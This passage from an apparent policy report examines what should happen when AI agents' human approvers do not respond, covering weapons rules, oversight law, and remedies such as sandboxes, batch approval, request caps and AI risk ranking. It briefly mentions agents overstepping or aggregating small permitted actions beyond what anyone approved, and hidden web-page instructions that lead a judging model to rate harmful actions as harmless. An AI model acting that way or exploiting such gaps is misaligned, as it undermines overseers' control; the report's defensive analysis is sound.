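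Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because communications links fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy doesn't prohibit these weapons, which could operate where communications are poor or the enemy blocks them. The HALO rule would remove much of that advantage for attacks on new targets, but it would also protect people near the battlefield from a weapon that nobody can call back.

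Missile defence is the strongest case for an exception to default-deny. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, a third of the time that Microsoft's example gives a manager to approve a bank transfer. If dozens arrive together, people can't approve each interception. Default-deny also works badly when the attacker can cause the silence, because an enemy who knew that the defence stopped when it lost contact would jam the link first.

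The 2023 directive and the HALO Act both exempt some defensive weapons from senior officials' review. To qualify, a weapon must have an operator supervising it, select only equipment, not people, as targets, and defend either places or vehicles with people in them or certain remotely piloted or autonomous craft. Under the bill, the exemption for defending people doesn't apply where the weapon would fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The bill exempts these weapons only from the review, so the rule on lost contact would still apply to an uncrewed launcher that defends a base and is operated over a radio link, though not to guns on a crewed ship.

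Missile defences also make mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Britain's inquiry found that the battery's missing communications equipment was one contributing factor, because it left the soldiers with a poorer picture of the airspace. A sensible exception would therefore be narrow. Before contact is lost, a commander could authorise the launcher to intercept objects that move like missiles towards the base, but only within a set area and for a set number of hours. The commander could also keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of that area.

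### No public rule for a silent approver

Apart from rules on weapons, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union seem to have no general rule on what a public body's AI agent must do when its human approver doesn't answer. Existing rules require human oversight but mostly leave this question to whoever sets up the software.

In the United States, OMB's memorandum of April 2025 requires suitable human oversight of high-impact AI and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The British government's *AI Playbook* of 2025 calls for officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Neither document specifies whether a request is approved or refused when the overseer does not answer.

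The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a default for unanswered requests, but only in one special case. Article 14 generally requires that people can override or stop a high-risk system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, it also forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If either doesn't answer, the authority can't act, so silence means refusal. The two-person rule doesn't apply in policing, migration and border control where the law treats it as disproportionate.

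Data protection law may also restrict default approval. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If an agent stops someone's benefits because no overseer answered in time, no person took part in the decision, so these limits would probably apply. The test in British law is now whether a person was meaningfully involved, and the law allows more automated decisions than before, with safeguards. An overseer who clicks a button two seconds after a request arrives might not count as meaningfully involved.

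### Giving reviewers less to read

The most direct remedy is for agents to ask fewer questions. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that its coding agent made 84% fewer permission requests in internal use when it ran in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and websites the agent can reach. The same cut would reduce the 10,000 requests to 1,600, which the 20 reviewers could read. But a sandbox works best for actions whose effects stay inside it, unlike a letter that stops somebody's benefits.

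*Batch approval* lets a reviewer approve a group of similar actions at once. Suppose 8,500 of the 10,000 requests fit 60 patterns, such as correcting a postcode in an address record, and each pattern takes half an hour to check. Checking them all takes 1,800 of the reviewers' 9,600 minutes, which leaves enough time to read the other 1,500 requests individually. Mistakenly approving a pattern affects about 140 actions on the first day, on average, and more on each day the approval lasts.

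AWS advises tying a standing approval to a specific command or resource, excluding risky actions, and making sure that somebody can revoke it. For requests to leave a sandbox, Joshi is stricter and lets a standing approval cover only an identical command. Yan's experiment is a reason for caution, because rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overstepping than reviewing actions one at a time, whether a person or an AI model did the reviewing. Many small actions can also add up to something that nobody would have approved as a whole. For example, an agent with standing permission to look up one address could look up 40,000. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on such totals one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

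A limit on the number of requests directly addresses the overload. If the agency may send only 1,920 a day, it has to decide which ones matter, and under default-allow it can no longer gain by sending more than the reviewers can read. The limit should apply to the whole agency, since otherwise it could run more agents to send more requests. Somebody must also check the size of each request, because an agency with few requests left might combine 50 small ones into a single broad one. Part of the limit should be reserved for urgent cases. Identical copies of a request need not count toward the limit if the software recognises them. In one of Fatmi's tests, a single approval answered 500 waiting processes.

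AI can help by summarising requests and choosing which ones people read first. Suppose an AI model ranks the 10,000 requests by risk and puts 450 of the 500 bad ones among the first 1,920. Under default-allow, careful reviewers would then let through 50 wrongful actions, compared with 404 if they read requests at random. Under default-deny, the same ranking does slightly worse than random reading, because reviewers spend more of their time on requests they refuse and approve only 1,470 good ones instead of 1,824. An agency with default-deny should have the model look for urgent requests that are likely to be good.

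Hidden instructions on a web page can also distort the ranking. If an agent has read the page, the same text may reach the model that judges the agent's request and cause it to rate a harmful action as harmless. AWS therefore recommends using fixed rules to make the final determination of risk, for example by sending every payment above a certain amount to a person regardless of the model's rating. The judging model may also miss the same problems as the agent's model, particularly if one company trained both. Reviewers could check for this by reading a random sample of the requests that the judging model ranked as safe.
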